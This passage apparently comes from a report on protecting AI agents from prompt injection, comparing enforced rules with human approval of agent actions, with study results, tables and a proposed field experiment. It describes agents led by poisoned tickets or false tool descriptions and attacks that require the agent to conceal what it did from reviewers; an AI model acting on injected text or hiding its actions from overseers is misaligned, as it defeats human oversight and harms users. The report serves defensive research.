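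Technical professionals did no better than others. Participants rated the medical task as the most serious but noticed only 7.3% of the attacks in it. The paper gives two different sets of group sizes, so the gap between the reminder and the alert may mean little, but the low overall rate is harder to dismiss. Most participants also judged finished work, which makes detection harder if the agent conceals what it did. Attacks in Gray Swan's public competition had to include such concealment to succeed.

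### What better prompts achieve

People judge requests better when they have the relevant facts. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to approve or reject 12 requests each, half of them harmful. Each person used one of four designs.

| Prompt | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact arguments added | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
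| User's restriction and full log added | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Same facts, with the consequence summarised | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The summary for the invoice case shows the reviewer that the agent built the attachment from raw invoice rows and is about to send it to the auditor. It doesn't label this a violation.

Most of the improvement came from adding information. The summary did better than the log by a further 7.9 percentage points after adjustment, but the 95% credible interval ran from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. The study had too few people to show whether the summary helped. When the violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with either design.

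These volunteers knew their job was to judge requests, half of which were harmful, while Anthropic's testers were coding and met one dangerous command. That probably explains much of the difference between the two studies. Real work is closer to the Anthropic study. A summary can also be wrong, since it comes from the same monitor that misses some violations. The researchers want a follow-up with deliberately false summaries to see whether people catch them.

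#### Asking less often

Supporters of human approval argue that people could judge well if agents asked only about a few important actions. The falling rejection rate in Anthropic's test supports asking less often. Few people would also spend the 55 minutes needed for 100 careful approvals a day, at 33 seconds each. But five out of six testers approved the dangerous command even early in a session, so reducing the number of prompts won't be enough.

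Users can approve a plan instead of each step. Anthropic's users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents, which suggests that they read them, although they may mostly be rejecting poor ideas rather than attacks. The agent also has to write the plan before it reads any untrusted text, as in CaMeL, because a plan written after reading a poisoned ticket may already include the attacker's steps.

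A person can also use information that the agent never had. In the altered-invoice fraud, a manager who phones the supplier on a known number can find out that the account is false. The call takes a few minutes, so it is practical for a change of bank details but not for every payment.

### Which actions each can protect

| Action | Rules | Human approval |
|---|---|---|
| Sending to fixed recipients | Reliable for where data goes, not for what the message contains | Adds little for routine messages |
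| Spending | Limits the loss if there is also a total | Useful for large or unusual payments |
| Reversible edits | Can allow them and keep the old version | Better afterwards, if someone looks in time |
| New recipient or changed bank details | Can block or pause every case | Good only with an independent check |
| Confidential file to an approved recipient | Needs the file's history and the user's restriction | Helps with full evidence, but people still miss many |
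| Advice, rankings and summaries | Can't judge the content | People rarely notice manipulation |

Neither approach works well in the last row, because the action itself looks normal and the harm comes from what the text leads someone to do. A doctor can check a discharge letter against the patient's record, but this repeats much of the assistant's work. Both approaches have the same weakness with any irreversible action that stays within the rules and that a reviewer can judge only from material the attacker supplied.

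### An experiment that would settle it

Existing studies test rules on small models or simulated tools, and test people on made-up tasks. A better experiment would run for several months in real organisations. Researchers would randomly assign teams to use enforced rules, approval by people who see the full evidence, or both, and every team would use the same model. The organisations' own staff would write the rules before anyone chose the attacks, and would update them as the work changed.

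Testers would then plant harmless imitations of attacks in about one in 1,000 actions. Half of the imitations would break an obvious limit, and half would look like part of the task. Some tools would have false descriptions, and some approval prompts would contain wrong summaries. The researchers would measure how many harmful actions were completed, how much legitimate work was blocked and how many hours were spent on rules and approvals.

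To reliably distinguish a 25% approval rate for harmful requests from a 33% rate, the experiment would need roughly 500 planted attacks in each group, and so about 500,000 actions per group. The attacks that resemble the task would be the most informative. If people with full evidence stopped most of those that the rules had let through, companies would have good reason to pay for human review. If they approved nearly all of them, an organisation would have to withhold the underlying access or accept the loss.
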